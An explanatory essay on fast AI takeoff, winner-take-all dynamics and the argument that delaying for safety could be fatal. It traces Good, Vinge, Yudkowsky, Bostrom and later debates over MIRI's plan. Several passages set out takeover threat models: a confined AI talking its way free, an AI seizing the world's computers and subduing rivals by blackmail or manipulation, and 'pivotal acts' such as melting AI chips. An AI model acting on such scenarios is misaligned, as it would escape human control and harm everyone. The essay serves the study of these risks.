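# Fast Takeoff, Winner-Take-All, and Why Delay for Safety Was Thought Fatal

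## Self-improving AI, takeoff and the cost of safety

A fast takeoff is a rise in an AI system's ability from roughly human level to far beyond it within days to months. Writers usually propose self-improvement as the cause. AI research is intellectual work, so an AI that does it well enough could build a better AI, which could then build a better one again. Many early writers on the dangers of AI, from the 1990s to the early 2010s, expected this to happen inside a single project. That project would leave every rival so far behind that its AI would determine humanity's future, whatever goals that AI had. On those assumptions, delay looked terrible, because a careless team could finish while a careful team spent an extra year making its AI safe, and the careful team's extra work would then be useless.

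### The intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, gave the classic statement of the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work. Since designing machines is one kind of intellectual work, this machine could design a better machine than any that people had made, and its successor could do the same in turn. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would leave human intelligence far behind.

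Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writings shaped much of the early debate on AI risk, quotes the same paragraph in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) but stops just before this condition, although few people have worried more about controlling such a machine. Good's paper opens by stating that human survival depends on building the machine early.

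Good's steps do not specify how long each round of redesign takes or how many machines take part. An explosion in which each generation took ten years to produce the next would satisfy all of them.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, expected the takeoff to be fast. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) listed four ways in which intelligence beyond the human level might arise: in a computer, in a large network together with its users, in people working very closely with computers, or in people whom biologists had improved. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He expected the change that followed to move faster than any earlier technical revolution, perhaps to the surprise of the researchers who set it off. He wrote that "a month or two (or a day or two)" afterwards, the world would already be in a post-human era.

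Vinge had little faith in safety measures. He thought a legal ban would only ensure that someone else got the technology first. Physical confinement would not hold a mind that thought a million times faster than its guards. Such a mind would have what felt like years to come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set it free. Built-in rules strict enough to be safe would leave a machine clearly weaker than one without them, and competition would favour the more dangerous model. That weakness would last as long as the machine ran (a *running penalty*), whereas the argument about fast takeoff mostly concerns a *one-time delay* before the machine runs.

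### Seed AI, threshold and takeoff

Vinge could imagine a machine waking up while somebody was adjusting its parameters. But *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) described a *seed AI*, which people would deliberately design to understand, modify and improve itself, with each improvement helping it make the next.

Yudkowsky contrasted self-improving AI with the growth of human knowledge, which has accelerated because knowing things makes it easier to find out more, even though human brains have hardly changed. A seed AI would also improve the intelligence that makes the discoveries. He expected this to matter little at first. A young seed AI would work on small pieces of its own code, using simple measures of success supplied by its programmers, who would do nearly all the important work. The AI's share of the work would grow with its understanding. Eventually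 it might be able to continue without them, because each round of improvements would reveal enough new ones for another round.

That point is the *threshold*, the level of capability at which takeoff begins. An example is an AI that can do the whole job of the team that built it.

Simple arithmetic shows why such a threshold might be sharp. Suppose an AI makes an improvement worth one unit of ability, and every improvement leads to further improvements worth *k* times as much. The total gain is 1 + *k* + *k*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *k*) for any *k* below 1. The AI gains two units in total if *k* is 0.5 and ten if *k* is 0.9, but once *k* reaches 1 the total grows without limit.

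Yudkowsky takes the letter *k* from nuclear physics, where it stands for the average number of new neutrons that each neutron in a pile of uranium produces. In Chicago on 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team pushed *k* past 1 by drawing a neutron-absorbing rod out of a pile in small steps. After each early step the neutron count rose and then levelled off. After the last one it kept climbing, doubling every two minutes until the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later. The pile's *k* was only 1.0006, and growth was slow because *k* stayed above 1 only with the small share of neutrons that fission products release after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a *k* of 1.0006, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. Self-sustaining growth can therefore be slow or fast at the same value of *k*, depending on how long each round of growth takes.

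Yudkowsky said he was not arguing by analogy, and the comparison doesn't help with prediction, where it would be most useful. Fermi had calculated beforehand that the pile would go critical between its 56th and 57th layers of bricks. Yudkowsky wrote in 2002 that nobody had any idea where the corresponding point lay for AI, or how fast progress would be beyond it.

*Takeoff* is the rise from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. A fast takeoff takes days to months, and a gradual one takes years or longer. Not all writers use these ranges. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) contrasted a "hard takeoff" of weeks or hours with a "slow takeoff" of months or years. A four-month takeoff would therefore be slow by his definition, although it is fast by the one used here.

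### Arrival date, speed and number of projects

People who argue about AI risk often conflate three things: when AI reaches the threshold, how fast it improves from there, and how many projects share in the improvement. Any one of these can change without the other two changing.

Good thought somebody would probably build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Nobody did, and the window Vinge predicted closes in 2030. But a failed forecast about the date does little to weaken the case for a fast takeoff. If a single project's AI climbed far past human ability in one week, the climb would be as steep, and its rivals as far behind, in 2029 as in 1999. The philosopher David Chalmers restated Good's argument in premises that separate the date from the speed. GreaterWrong's *Intelligence explosion* reproduces them: there will be AI "before long", then AI that surpasses it "soon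 after", then AI that surpasses that one "soon after" again. A reader can reject "before long" and still accept both uses of "soon after".

In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) said they did not know when an intelligence explosion would come, but argued that it might be sudden. They thought software was the bottleneck. If hardware kept improving while researchers struggled with the software, there might already be enough computers to run many copies of the right program at high speed when it was finally written. On that reasoning, a later arrival could bring a faster takeoff, so expecting AI to arrive late is not a reason to expect a slow takeoff.

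The speed of takeoff can vary even if the date and the number of projects stay the same. If one laboratory crosses the threshold in 2030, its AI might be far beyond human ability a week later, provided it can get what it needs by rewriting its own code and renting more computers. It might take until 2045 if every improvement has to wait for a new generation of chip factories. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, concerns a case in between, with a century of technological progress in a few years. Hardly anybody living through that would call it slow, but it would be gradual by the definition above.

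For the number of projects there is a well-known example from the economist Robin Hanson. He modelled an economy in which computers run emulations of scanned human brains, so that anyone with capital can turn it into skilled labour. By Yudkowsky's summary, the world economy in Hanson's model doubles in size every few months or so. That is very fast growth, and it belongs to a whole economy. No single machine or firm supplies more than a sliver of it. Compare the scenario that Yudkowsky treated as his default in 2001, in which one seed AI becomes superintelligent, develops advanced nanotechnology and ends up with the potential for nearly absolute physical power over the world. Growth could be just as quick in both cases. In Hanson's it has thousands of owners, and in Yudkowsky's it has one. (The two are not measuring quite the same thing: Hanson's model tracks economic output, and contains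 no agent smarter than a human.)

The *lead* connects the speed of takeoff to the number of projects. It is the time by which one project would reach a given capability before its nearest rival. If one laboratory crosses the threshold on 1 March and the next would cross it on 1 September, the lead is six months. Whether that is a lot depends on how long takeoff lasts. If it lasts a week, the first AI finishes takeoff nearly six months before the rival starts. If it lasts twenty years, the rival stays six months behind throughout, assuming the gap neither grows nor shrinks. Much of the later dispute is about that assumption.

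### One winner or several

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the usual word for a world with one winner, *singleton*. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, one that can fend off every threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its domain, such as taxes and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that nobody could stop. The United Nations is not one, since its member states can defy it.

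Bostrom thought a singleton could be good or bad. A good one could end arms races, which independent states may be unable to do. A bad one would be worse than a bad state, because no neighbours could overtake it, invade it or take in its refugees. He thought it more likely than not that life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. This does not imply that the first powerful AI will take over, since he had several routes in mind, including the slow growth of international institutions and a political reaction to some great catastrophe. A breakthrough in AI was another, because an agency with a decisive lead could use its technology to stop the others from catching up. He later popularised the name *decisive strategic advantage* for this position.

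In a *multipolar outcome*, several AI developers or AI systems hold comparable power and none can dominate. For example, the best systems of three companies in three countries might be a few months apart, with each company able to hurt the other two but not shut them down.

### Friendly AI and the price of being slower

If there is only one winner, the outcome depends heavily on the goals of the winner's machine. *Friendly AI* was Yudkowsky's early term for an AI whose goals reliably benefit humanity. He meant it to cover both machines just capable of making plans in the real world and those far beyond human ability. An unfriendly AI need not be malicious. In one of his examples, an AI is told to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, and converts the Solar System, including humanity, into computing hardware to do so. A Friendly AI would understand that nobody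 wanted the problem solved that way. It would also have to keep acting on that understanding as it rewrote itself. Yudkowsky and colleagues thought a self-improving AI might need to make a million successive changes to its code without a catastrophic one.

Early writers on the subject commonly expected a safe design to take longer, because its builders would have to do two things a careless project could skip: specify goals that captured complicated human values, and keep those goals stable through every round of self-improvement.

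The total time or performance lost by making AI safe is called the *safety tax* or *alignment tax*. In most industries, a firm that spends more on safety than its competitors loses some business. Yudkowsky and colleagues feared a worse outcome in AI, an arms race that the competitor most willing to give up safety for speed might win.

How much a delay for safety matters depends on how long takeoff lasts and whether the first project to cross the threshold can hold the others down. Suppose a careful project has a six-month lead, but safety work delays it by nine months, so it reaches the threshold three months after a careless rival. If the rival's AI has by then made itself the only power in the world, everyone has lost the future because of those three months. If takeoff lasts ten years, or if five companies cross the threshold in the same year and none can hold the others down, the careful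 project may lose only a few customers.

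## How early writers came to think the first AI would settle everything, 2001 to 2014

Yudkowsky, the writer usually associated with the argument that delay is fatal, did not hold that view at first. In 2001 he thought safety would add so little work that a careful project could easily take it on. By 2006 he thought that the first powerful AI had to be Friendly and that, in the worst case, researchers would have to redo thirty years of work before they could build a Friendly one. Bostrom published the best-known version of the argument in 2014.

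Earlier still, Yudkowsky believed that the Singularity (the arrival of minds smarter than humans) was invulnerable, as he recalled in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, an essay about his past mistakes. He thought nanotechnology might wipe out humanity first, but if humanity survived, the Singularity would come and would be too smart to be corrupted. Someone who believes this has a reason to hurry the Singularity and no reason to delay it for safety work.

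### Safety as a small expense

By June 2001, Yudkowsky thought a superintelligence could go badly wrong. *Creating Friendly AI*, which he wrote for the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), is a nearly book-length work on how to prevent that. But he didn't expect prevention to take long. He predicted that even a project working as fast as it could toward a self-improving AI would spend at least ten times as many programmer-hours on everything else as on Friendliness.

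If everything else takes 1,000 programmer-years, Friendliness adds at most 100, so a rival that skips it saves at most about 9% of the total. Yudkowsky thought such a saving would probably be insignificant compared with the differences in money and talent between projects.

The forecast came from his own untested theory of how to build a Friendly AI, and it counted only hours of programming. He thought Friendliness might require a deeper understanding than AI itself, and that understanding could take years to reach even if the resulting code filled only a few pages. He was reassured by his assumption that the brightest researchers would run the most advanced projects and would also be the most likely to see the safety problem and solve it. He argued that a government review board would help only if some leading project was less competent than the board.

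He made an exception for very abundant computing power. He pictured the intelligence needed to create AI as a line, far above the human level, that sinks as computers improve. Below it is a row of peaks, one for each leading project, and AI arrives when the line touches the tallest peak. The intelligence needed to work out a theory of Friendliness stays the same, because faster computers don't help with that. Only a brilliant team can build AI early, and that team may well be brilliant enough to make it Friendly, but duller teams can also build it later.

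With enough computing power, programmers could also use directed evolution, generating huge numbers of programs, keeping the best, varying them and repeating the process. Yudkowsky thought this made Friendliness harder to achieve. Evolution would do most of the other work, leaving Friendliness as the programmers' main job. A project that "cheated" by skipping it would save most of its programmers' time and finish ahead of the others. He guessed that humanity might get through this with ten leading projects, but not with a hundred.

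He gave no calculation, but the chance that no project cheats falls quickly as the number of projects grows. If each project has a 5% chance of cheating, independently of the rest, the chance that none cheats is about 60% with ten projects and about 0.6% with a hundred.

A careful team might also want to hold its AI back during takeoff. Yudkowsky called this a controlled ascent and wanted it to be fast. It had to take little time compared with the usual differences in speed between projects, and a team with a shorter lead had less time for it. Suppose a rival is equally likely to reach the threshold at any point in the two years after the careful team does. A two-week pause lets the rival catch up about 2% of the time, and a one-year pause half the time. With ten such independent rivals, at least one catches up during a two-week pause about 18% of the time.

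The argument that delay could be fatal already existed in 2001, but as a special case for a world with too much hardware. Most of Yudkowsky's reasons for hurrying were different. He wanted a Friendly AI soon after AI first became possible, because every year that Friendly AI research fell behind the growth of computing made careless AI easier to build without making Friendliness any easier to achieve. He also wanted it before advanced nanotechnology, because he thought safe AI would reduce the danger from nanotechnology more than safe nanotechnology would reduce the danger from AI.

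He did not think a ban would work, because some countries would ignore it and improving computers would put AI within reach of smaller and smaller groups, and eventually of a lone hacker in a basement. He also worried that people who found every risk of extinction equally unacceptable would choose badly. They might reject a plan with a 20% risk in favor of one with a 5% chance of no risk and a 95% chance of a 90% risk, even though the overall risk of the second plan is 85.5%.

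He did expect a single winner, though his reason had little to do with anyone's lead. He imagined one seed AI after another growing into a superintelligence and taking its own territory behind perfect defences. Most of them would be good, but sooner or later one would be an aggressor and would consume everybody in the Solar System who was not behind another superintelligence's defences. He therefore thought a Friendly AI would probably choose to become a sort of operating system for the whole Solar System, though he didn't want its programmers to decide this in advance. His reason for expecting just one superintelligence would no longer hold if somebody showed that many independent ones could live together safely.

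### The careless version becomes the easy one

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) made finishing first a condition of success. A team had to raise the money, find the people, solve the technical problems of both AI and Friendly AI, and then start its superintelligence before anyone else threw together an AI that could improve itself but was not Friendly.

He compared this with "the easier problem of wiping out the human species", and listed several ways to do it. A team could find techniques by trial and error and combine them without knowing why they worked. It could use directed evolution. It could learn to keep an AI's goal fixed through every round of self-improvement without understanding goals well enough to pick a safe one. Or it could rely on brute force, which got easier every year as computers improved, while Friendliness did not.

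In 2001 he had relied on the leading teams also being the ones that understood most, but in this list a team can win the race with very little understanding. Even if his old estimate of programmer-hours was right, it would hardly matter, because the careless team saves the years that a careful team spends working out what to program.

Most of the paper is about what a Friendly AI should aim for. Yudkowsky proposed humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up farther together. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so his volition in Yudkowsky's sense is box B even though his decision is box A. An AI would have to make the same sort of inference for everyone alive and act where the results agreed. It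 would need less agreement to prevent something than to steer humanity into one particular future. If people's wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate, a young Friendly AI should leave the matter pending and call a programmer, or shut itself down.

A company with one AI product among many could aim to please its customers, whereas a project that expected its AI to settle everything would need a goal suitable for six billion people. To meet that goal, the AI would have to be generally intelligent and then learn to predict what people would want after years of reflection, which Yudkowsky thought hopeless by ordinary programming, and a rival could skip all this work. Yudkowsky did consider arguments about the goal premature, like planning the party after a revolution that nobody had yet shown they could win.

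### The first-mover effect

Yudkowsky (2006) stated the idea most precisely in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a draft chapter for the collection *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press, 2008).

He sorted plans for reducing a risk by how many people have to cooperate. A *unanimous* strategy needs everyone, because one person or a small group can wreck it. A *majoritarian* strategy needs most of some large body, such as a legislature, a country's voters or the member states of the United Nations. A *local* strategy needs only enough talent, money and determination in one place to do a particular job. He thought unanimous strategies were unworkable, though people kept proposing them, and that majoritarian ones sometimes succeeded after decades of campaigning. He thought local ones were usually the best choice, since raising $100 million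 is hard but much easier than changing world politics.

The scheme favours acceleration over delay. Halting a dangerous technology takes a unanimous strategy, and slowing it takes a majoritarian one, which is difficult. Speeding up a desirable technology takes only a local strategy, so a small group can start on its own.

The kind of strategy that could work for AI depended on what AIs would be able to do to people and to one another. Yudkowsky thought nobody could choose what those abilities would be, any more than they could choose the speed of light, and he described four possibilities.

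| What AIs can do | Strategy | Who has to build safely |
|---|---|---|
| The first AI cannot cause a global catastrophe by itself, and a majority of Friendly AIs can protect people from an unfriendly minority | Majoritarian | Most builders |
| The first AI cannot cause a global catastrophe by itself, and one Friendly AI working with human institutions can hold off any number of unfriendly ones | Easy local | One builder, at any point |
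| The first AI past some key threshold can wipe out humanity if it is unfriendly and can protect humanity if it is Friendly | Difficult local | The first builder |
| One unfriendly AI can wipe out humanity despite the Friendly ones, and no AI can stop people from building more | Unanimous | Every builder, for ever |

The majoritarian case resembles the world before nuclear and biological weapons, when most people cooperated and the rest could do damage but not end civilisation. Governments could require AI researchers to publish their safety methods, or punish those whose AIs did harm. Some researchers would still make mistakes, but civilisation would survive them.

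Yudkowsky thought humanity was doomed in the unanimous case, and he was glad that this case seemed unlikely. He used the card analogy again, this time for a series of human builders. If they keep making AIs and nothing can stop them, one of them eventually deals the ace of clubs. A plan to build AIs that deliberately stop improving at some fixed level has the same problem. Unless these limited AIs can defeat or prevent unlimited ones, somebody will still build an unlimited one.

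The difficult local case is the one he expected. He called it a *first-mover effect*: the outcome for intelligent life from Earth depends mainly on the makeup of whichever mind first reaches some key threshold of intelligence. It needs two assumptions:

1. The first AI past the threshold can wipe out humanity if it is unfriendly.
2. The first AI past the same threshold, if it is Friendly, can stop a hostile AI from coming into existence or from harming people, or can find some other way to ensure that intelligent life from Earth survives and prospers.

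The second assumption is easy to overlook, but there is little point in finishing first without it, because a Friendly AI that could not hold back the next project would only delay the disaster. If both assumptions hold, the power that would make an unfriendly winner fatal would also make a Friendly winner enough to prevent the disaster.

Yudkowsky's "key threshold" is broader than the threshold at which takeoff begins, as three examples from the chapter show. In the first, an AI's improvement becomes self-sustaining, and the AI becomes superintelligent within weeks. Other projects are too few and far between for any to catch up before it can overcome all opposition.

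In his second example, one AI works out how proteins fold three days before a rival AI and invents nanotechnology six hours before it. The first AI then uses its nanotechnology to disable the rival's research. The key threshold here is rapid infrastructure, meaning any quick way to act on the physical world at large scale. In the third example, an AI takes over the internet's computers and keeps other AIs out. It can then deal with rival projects by economic domination, covert action, blackmail or manipulation.

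A long lead matters only in the first of these. In the second, a lead of a few hours is enough, because the winner's weapon takes effect before the loser can finish its own. In the third, the winner doesn't even need to improve itself very quickly if it can seize a resource that only one AI can hold. Two projects could therefore stay almost even for years and still end with a single winner. But these examples assume much more about what an AI could do with a slight lead, and the chapter presents them as conceivable, without giving probabilities.

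### The first AI must be Friendly

Yudkowsky concluded that the first AI must be Friendly. Because of a first-mover effect, he reasoned, someone had to get Friendliness right only once and in one place. But they had to succeed on the first attempt, before anyone else built an AI to a lower standard.

He hedged this more than later summaries of his view suggest. He thought sharp jumps in intelligence were more likely than not, partly because humans had so far outrun chimpanzees. But he wouldn't offer a narrow estimate, and he wanted a strategy that would leave people no worse off if no jump came. In that case, he wrote, it should be possible to switch to making a majority of AIs Friendly. He compared preparing for a jump to building a bridge for trucks, which will also carry cars, whereas a bridge built for cars may collapse under a truck.

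The comparison works well for technical safety, since a method that keeps an AI's goals stable through a week of rapid self-improvement would probably also work over ten years. The comparison works less well for haste. A project that expects a sudden jump may cut short its checks, keep its research secret or push others to speed up, and it can't easily undo those things if the jump doesn't come.

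Meanwhile, his view of how long safety would take had changed a great deal. In 2001 he thought Friendliness would take at most a tenth as much programming as the rest of the AI. In 2006 he wrote that nobody could invent it when the need arose and plug it into a finished design as a module. He worried about neural networks, because their users could not tell how they reached their decisions, and about evolutionary methods, because they did not reliably preserve a goal. The worst outcome he described was that mature, public techniques would be enough to build an unfriendly AI, but nobody could use them to build a Friendly one without redoing the last three decades of AI research. He also thought people might need ten years of study before they could do good work on the problem, as he believed they did in music or mathematics.

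The strategy requires the careful team to finish first, even though it gives that team far more to do. A large lead would solve the problem, and so would a design different enough from everyone else's to offer a shorter route. Otherwise the careful team's best hope is that the careless teams will fail for a long time.

The fatal delay that the chapter explicitly warns about is a wait for smarter people. Some of Yudkowsky's contemporaries hoped to enhance human intelligence first and leave Friendly AI to the enhanced humans. He compared this to inflating a bird to the size of a Boeing 747, and wrote that the wait could be fatal if it turned out to be easier to build the aircraft from scratch. He was not very confident about this either, and said he might change jobs if somebody found a form of enhancement that was easier, safer and powerful enough.

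By 2013 Yudkowsky was treating the speed of AI self-improvement more as a research question than as a settled premise. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* posed several open problems about the returns an AI would get from using its intelligence to make itself more intelligent. He thought the answers mattered for policy and that hardly anyone had studied the problems.

### The Institute's plan to build it

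If the first AI must be Friendly, and nobody else is trying to make it so, the obvious plan is to build it yourself. The Singularity Institute had adopted this plan well before the 2006 chapter. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky wrote that the Institute had launched a Friendly AI project and was also trying to persuade other projects to take up Friendliness. In a video that went online in 2011, he said that his job was to work out how to build a Friendly AI and then to build one, because someone had to do it and "'Someone' is us."

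Yudkowsky and colleagues also described the Institute's purpose more generally, as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion, which an organisation could do without ever building an AI. Both descriptions circulated at about the same time, and people later remembered the Institute by one or the other.

*What if AI doesn't quite go FOOM?*, a forum post whose title used the community's slang for a very fast takeoff, asked whether anyone was doing anything about an unfriendly AI besides rushing to finish a Friendly one. It suggested building a less ambitious AI as a stopgap. This AI's only goal would be to keep anything from seizing the world's computing resources until the Institute had worked out how to implement coherent extrapolated volition. That goal would be much simpler, but the AI would still have to arrive before its unfriendly rivals and be strong enough to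 hold them off, so both of Yudkowsky's assumptions would still apply.

### Bostrom's version

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the premise to a much larger audience and tied it more explicitly to the speed of takeoff. He divided takeoffs into fast ones, lasting minutes to days, moderate ones, lasting months or years, and slow ones, lasting decades or centuries. In a fast takeoff, he argued, the first project would almost certainly finish before a second one began. In a slow one, several projects might well be taking off at the same time. In a moderate one, either outcome was possible. He thought an explosive takeoff was more likely than a slow one, and offered an equation for the speed of takeoff.

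Bostrom also distinguished between gaining a decisive strategic advantage and using it, two steps that the first-mover effect combines. A project might gain the advantage but not use it, out of caution or scruple, and a singleton would follow only if it did. Yudkowsky's two assumptions concern what the first AI *can* do, but Bostrom also asked whether the project or its AI would choose to do it. He thought a superintelligent AI was less likely to hold back than a human government.

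From there, the case for alarm was much the same as before: a great many possible goals would give a superintelligence with such an advantage reasons to take resources that people need. In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, a short essay from the same year, Luke Muehlhauser and Bostrom warned that control of the future might pass suddenly from humans to machines. Muehlhauser was then the executive director of MIRI, so by this point Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher, was making the case together with people who hoped to build the AI themselves.

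*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), a much later essay, states the consequence for safety most bluntly. On the single-winner view, a team that knows how to give an AI the right goals must also build it first. If the winning team gets the goals wrong, everyone is doomed, even if the team in second place would have got them right. If safety takes extra work, the essay describes the trade-off between safety and racing as extremely sharp once anybody starts to race. In 2001 Yudkowsky had accepted that safety took some extra work, but expected it to be too little to decide who won.

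### The quarrel over the plan

Wei Dai (2025), in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, argued that the plan was bad even given what people knew at the time. Dai, a cryptographer, had objected to it since 2004, when he suggested the Institute might do more good by publicising the dangers of unsafe AI and studying how to make people more intelligent.

One of Dai's criticisms concerned what a race does to safety work. He argued that a small team, working fast and in secret, could not be confident that it had found every hidden flaw in its design. A cautious team would therefore never switch the AI on, which would make the plan pointless, and a team that did switch it on would be reckless. Dai pointed to cryptography, where experts have published security proofs that the whole field was free to attack, and someone has still found years later that an assumption was wrong. One commenter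 replied that experts can sometimes know that a system is secure in a particular sense, even though many others fool themselves. That is true, but in the fast-takeoff scenario a team that has fooled itself gets no second attempt.

Dai had four other complaints. The team would rely on its own novel and controversial theory of ethics. A handful of people would at some point hold the power to change or destroy the world. Most of the world would not have agreed to this if asked. And the plan encouraged others, including DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race, and made it harder for people who wanted a pause to be heard.

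The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued the other side in a reply to Dai, which he described as about three-quarters his honest opinion. He thought the complaint about DeepMind confused trying to build a Friendly AI with telling people how important superintelligence would be. Dai's evidence was that Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, first encountered the idea of general AI in a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000, and that Yudkowsky later introduced Legg to the investor Peter Thiel. This evidence supports Byrnes, because neither event required the Institute to have a plan to build anything. Byrnes guessed that DeepMind's founders expected the Institute to fail at building powerful AI and did not see it as a competitor.

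The participants also disagreed about whether this had ever been the plan. Dai's first version said that MIRI had meant to reduce risk by building a Friendly AI "to take over the world". Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected. He had spent several hours a week with MIRI's researchers for about a decade, and remembered them as trying to make technical progress, build up a research field and improve the judgement of the people who would make the important decisions. He thought trying to take over the world was very different from advising whoever was going to build powerful AI anyway to use it to prevent a catastrophe. Dai softened his wording to a "world-altering" Friendly AI.

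Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, remembered something closer to Dai's account. People at MIRI had discussed *pivotal acts*, which meant using a limited AI to do something large enough to keep others from building a dangerous one, such as melting all the specialised chips that AI needs. When she suggested using AI to earn billions of dollars instead, they told her a pivotal act had to be much bigger. She thought it was unclear how far MIRI meant to do any of this itself. Another commenter thought, without much confidence, that the switch from an all-powerful Friendly AI to a limited one happened around 2016.

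Much of this disagreement is probably about dates. Yudkowsky's statements from 2001 and 2011 show that the Institute, or at least its leading thinker, meant to build a world-altering AI itself. Taylor also found a passage from around 2013 in which Yudkowsky said he usually talked about MIRI, or something equivalent to it, creating Friendly AI. Habryka mostly remembers later years, and he came to accept that there had been a real strategic debate earlier. There is much less evidence that MIRI still intended to build such an AI itself after 2014, and it kept its research confidential for some of that period.

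Byrnes's main defence was that Dai had not compared the plan with the alternatives. As he understood them, its supporters had always thought it a very bad plan and every other plan worse. He thought someone was going to build superintelligence, since it would take mostly ideas and not much computing power. He argued that an international laboratory would bring the same untested ethics, hidden flaws and concentrated power, and that if it paused to wait for the world's agreement, somebody else would finish first. Dai's own alternative was to produce many more geniuses through cloning or embryo selection and try to delay all serious AI work until they had grown up. Byrnes doubted that this would help, since the geniuses already alive had done more to advance unfriendly AI than Friendly AI. It would also require every serious AI project in the world to wait at least twenty years.

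## The argument that delay is fatal, premise by premise

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander gave a plain version of the argument in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), a criticism of the newly founded OpenAI. He imagined a race between two builders. Dr. Good knows that a badly designed AI could destroy humanity, so he will test his design for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral just wants to finish first. Dr. Good's AI would protect human values if he won, while a win for Dr. Amoral would probably cut humanity's future short. Because Dr. Amoral skips years of testing, he "will win any fair fight".

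Like Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's versions, the story needs five premises:

1. Takeoff is fast.
2. One project goes through takeoff alone, finishing before any other begins.
3. That project gains a decisive strategic advantage.
4. The result is permanent and reflects the goals of the winner's AI.
5. Safety work costs a careful project more time than its lead over a careless rival.

It follows that a careless project decides the future.

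The five premises imply a bad future only if the careless project's AI also has harmful goals. Bostrom thought it probably would, because a very intelligent AI could have almost any final goal, and one that cared only about calculating the digits of pi would be much easier to build than one that cared about human welfare. Someone who disagrees with him could accept all five premises and still not care very much which project wins.

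### Taking away one premise at a time

If takeoff lasted ten years, one project could go through it alone only if it had a lead of more than ten years. Other people would also have time to react. Alexander thought a government would probably step in once somebody became about a quarter as powerful as it was, so the owner of an AI could overpower the government only if the AI grew too quickly for officials to notice or respond. Anyone who expects both a slow takeoff and a single dominant project therefore needs another reason to expect that dominance. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) offered one, but he later wrote that the argument contained a big mistake.

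Suppose takeoff is fast, but five projects enter it in the same week. A careful project that is a day late can still be one of the five, and its AI will develop alongside those of the careless projects. If one Friendly AI can hold off four unfriendly ones, as in Yudkowsky's easy local case, the delay did no harm. If it can't, finishing a day earlier would have helped only if the extra day gave its AI enough time to stop the others.

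A project could also go through takeoff alone and still not dominate anyone. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, pointed out that an AI might be more capable than the rest of humanity combined without giving anyone a decisive strategic advantage. Its maker might sell versions of it to many organisations, which would use them for their own ends, so the AI would not act as one agent.

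In a guest note for the same discussion, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that new technologies usually spread, because a small group earns more by selling or leasing an invention than by hoarding it. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete everyone else. Even that would bring it to the equivalent of $10 trillion, about an eighth of world output in 2014. One commenter objected that a project need not outproduce the whole world if it can overpower a few armies or steal what others make. Christiano replied that the project would then have to be better at theft than everyone else, and that a rich firm is more likely to have its own property seized. If he is right, a careless project that finishes first would make a fortune, but a careful project could still enter the market later.

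The premise about permanence combines two claims. The first is that the winner's dominance will last. If it lasts only a few years, a careful project may get another chance, although the winner could do terrible damage in the meantime. Alexander noted that the United States was once the only country with nuclear weapons, mostly failed to press its advantage, and let the Soviet Union steal the plans. The second claim is that the AI's own goals shape the result. If the winning team could correct its AI afterwards, or if every superintelligence turned out to be kind, as Yudkowsky once believed, the builders' carelessness would matter much less.

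Finally, suppose the careful project's lead is long enough to finish its safety work. Then the careful project wins, and the conditions that made a careless victory frightening work in its favour. A fast takeoff leaves the careless rival no time to catch up, and the victory is permanent, so the good result lasts. Alexander wrote that people had always hoped for an unfair race of this kind, in which the best researchers understood the stakes and joined Dr. Good.

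### How much delay loses the race

Whether a delay is fatal depends on three lengths of time:

- *L* is the careful project's lead if it does no safety work.
- *d* is the delay that safety work adds before it reaches the threshold.
- *T* is the time from the threshold to a decisive strategic advantage. It may be shorter than the whole takeoff, since a project needs only enough power to stop its rivals.

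Time is measured from the day the careful project would have crossed the threshold without safety work. With safety work, it crosses at time *d*, while its careless rival crosses at time *L*. If both then take time *T* to gain a decisive advantage, the careful project gains it at *d* + *T* and the rival at *L* + *T*.

The careless rival wins alone only if it gains its advantage before the careful project crosses the threshold, that is, if *d* − *L* is greater than *T*. The careful project wins alone only if *L* − *d* is greater than *T*. If neither difference is greater than *T*, the two takeoffs overlap.

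Suppose the careful project has a six-month lead:

| Safety delay | Careful project's position | If *T* is one week | If *T* is three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 months ahead | Careful project wins alone | Takeoffs overlap |
| 8 months | 2 months behind | Careless project wins alone | Takeoffs overlap |

If *T* is one week, the extra four months of safety work let the careless project win alone. If *T* is three years, the same four months determine which project is two months ahead during a 36-month climb. The careless project would then win alone only if safety work took more than 42 months. The careful project could not win alone even if it did no safety work, because its six-month lead is much shorter than the climb.

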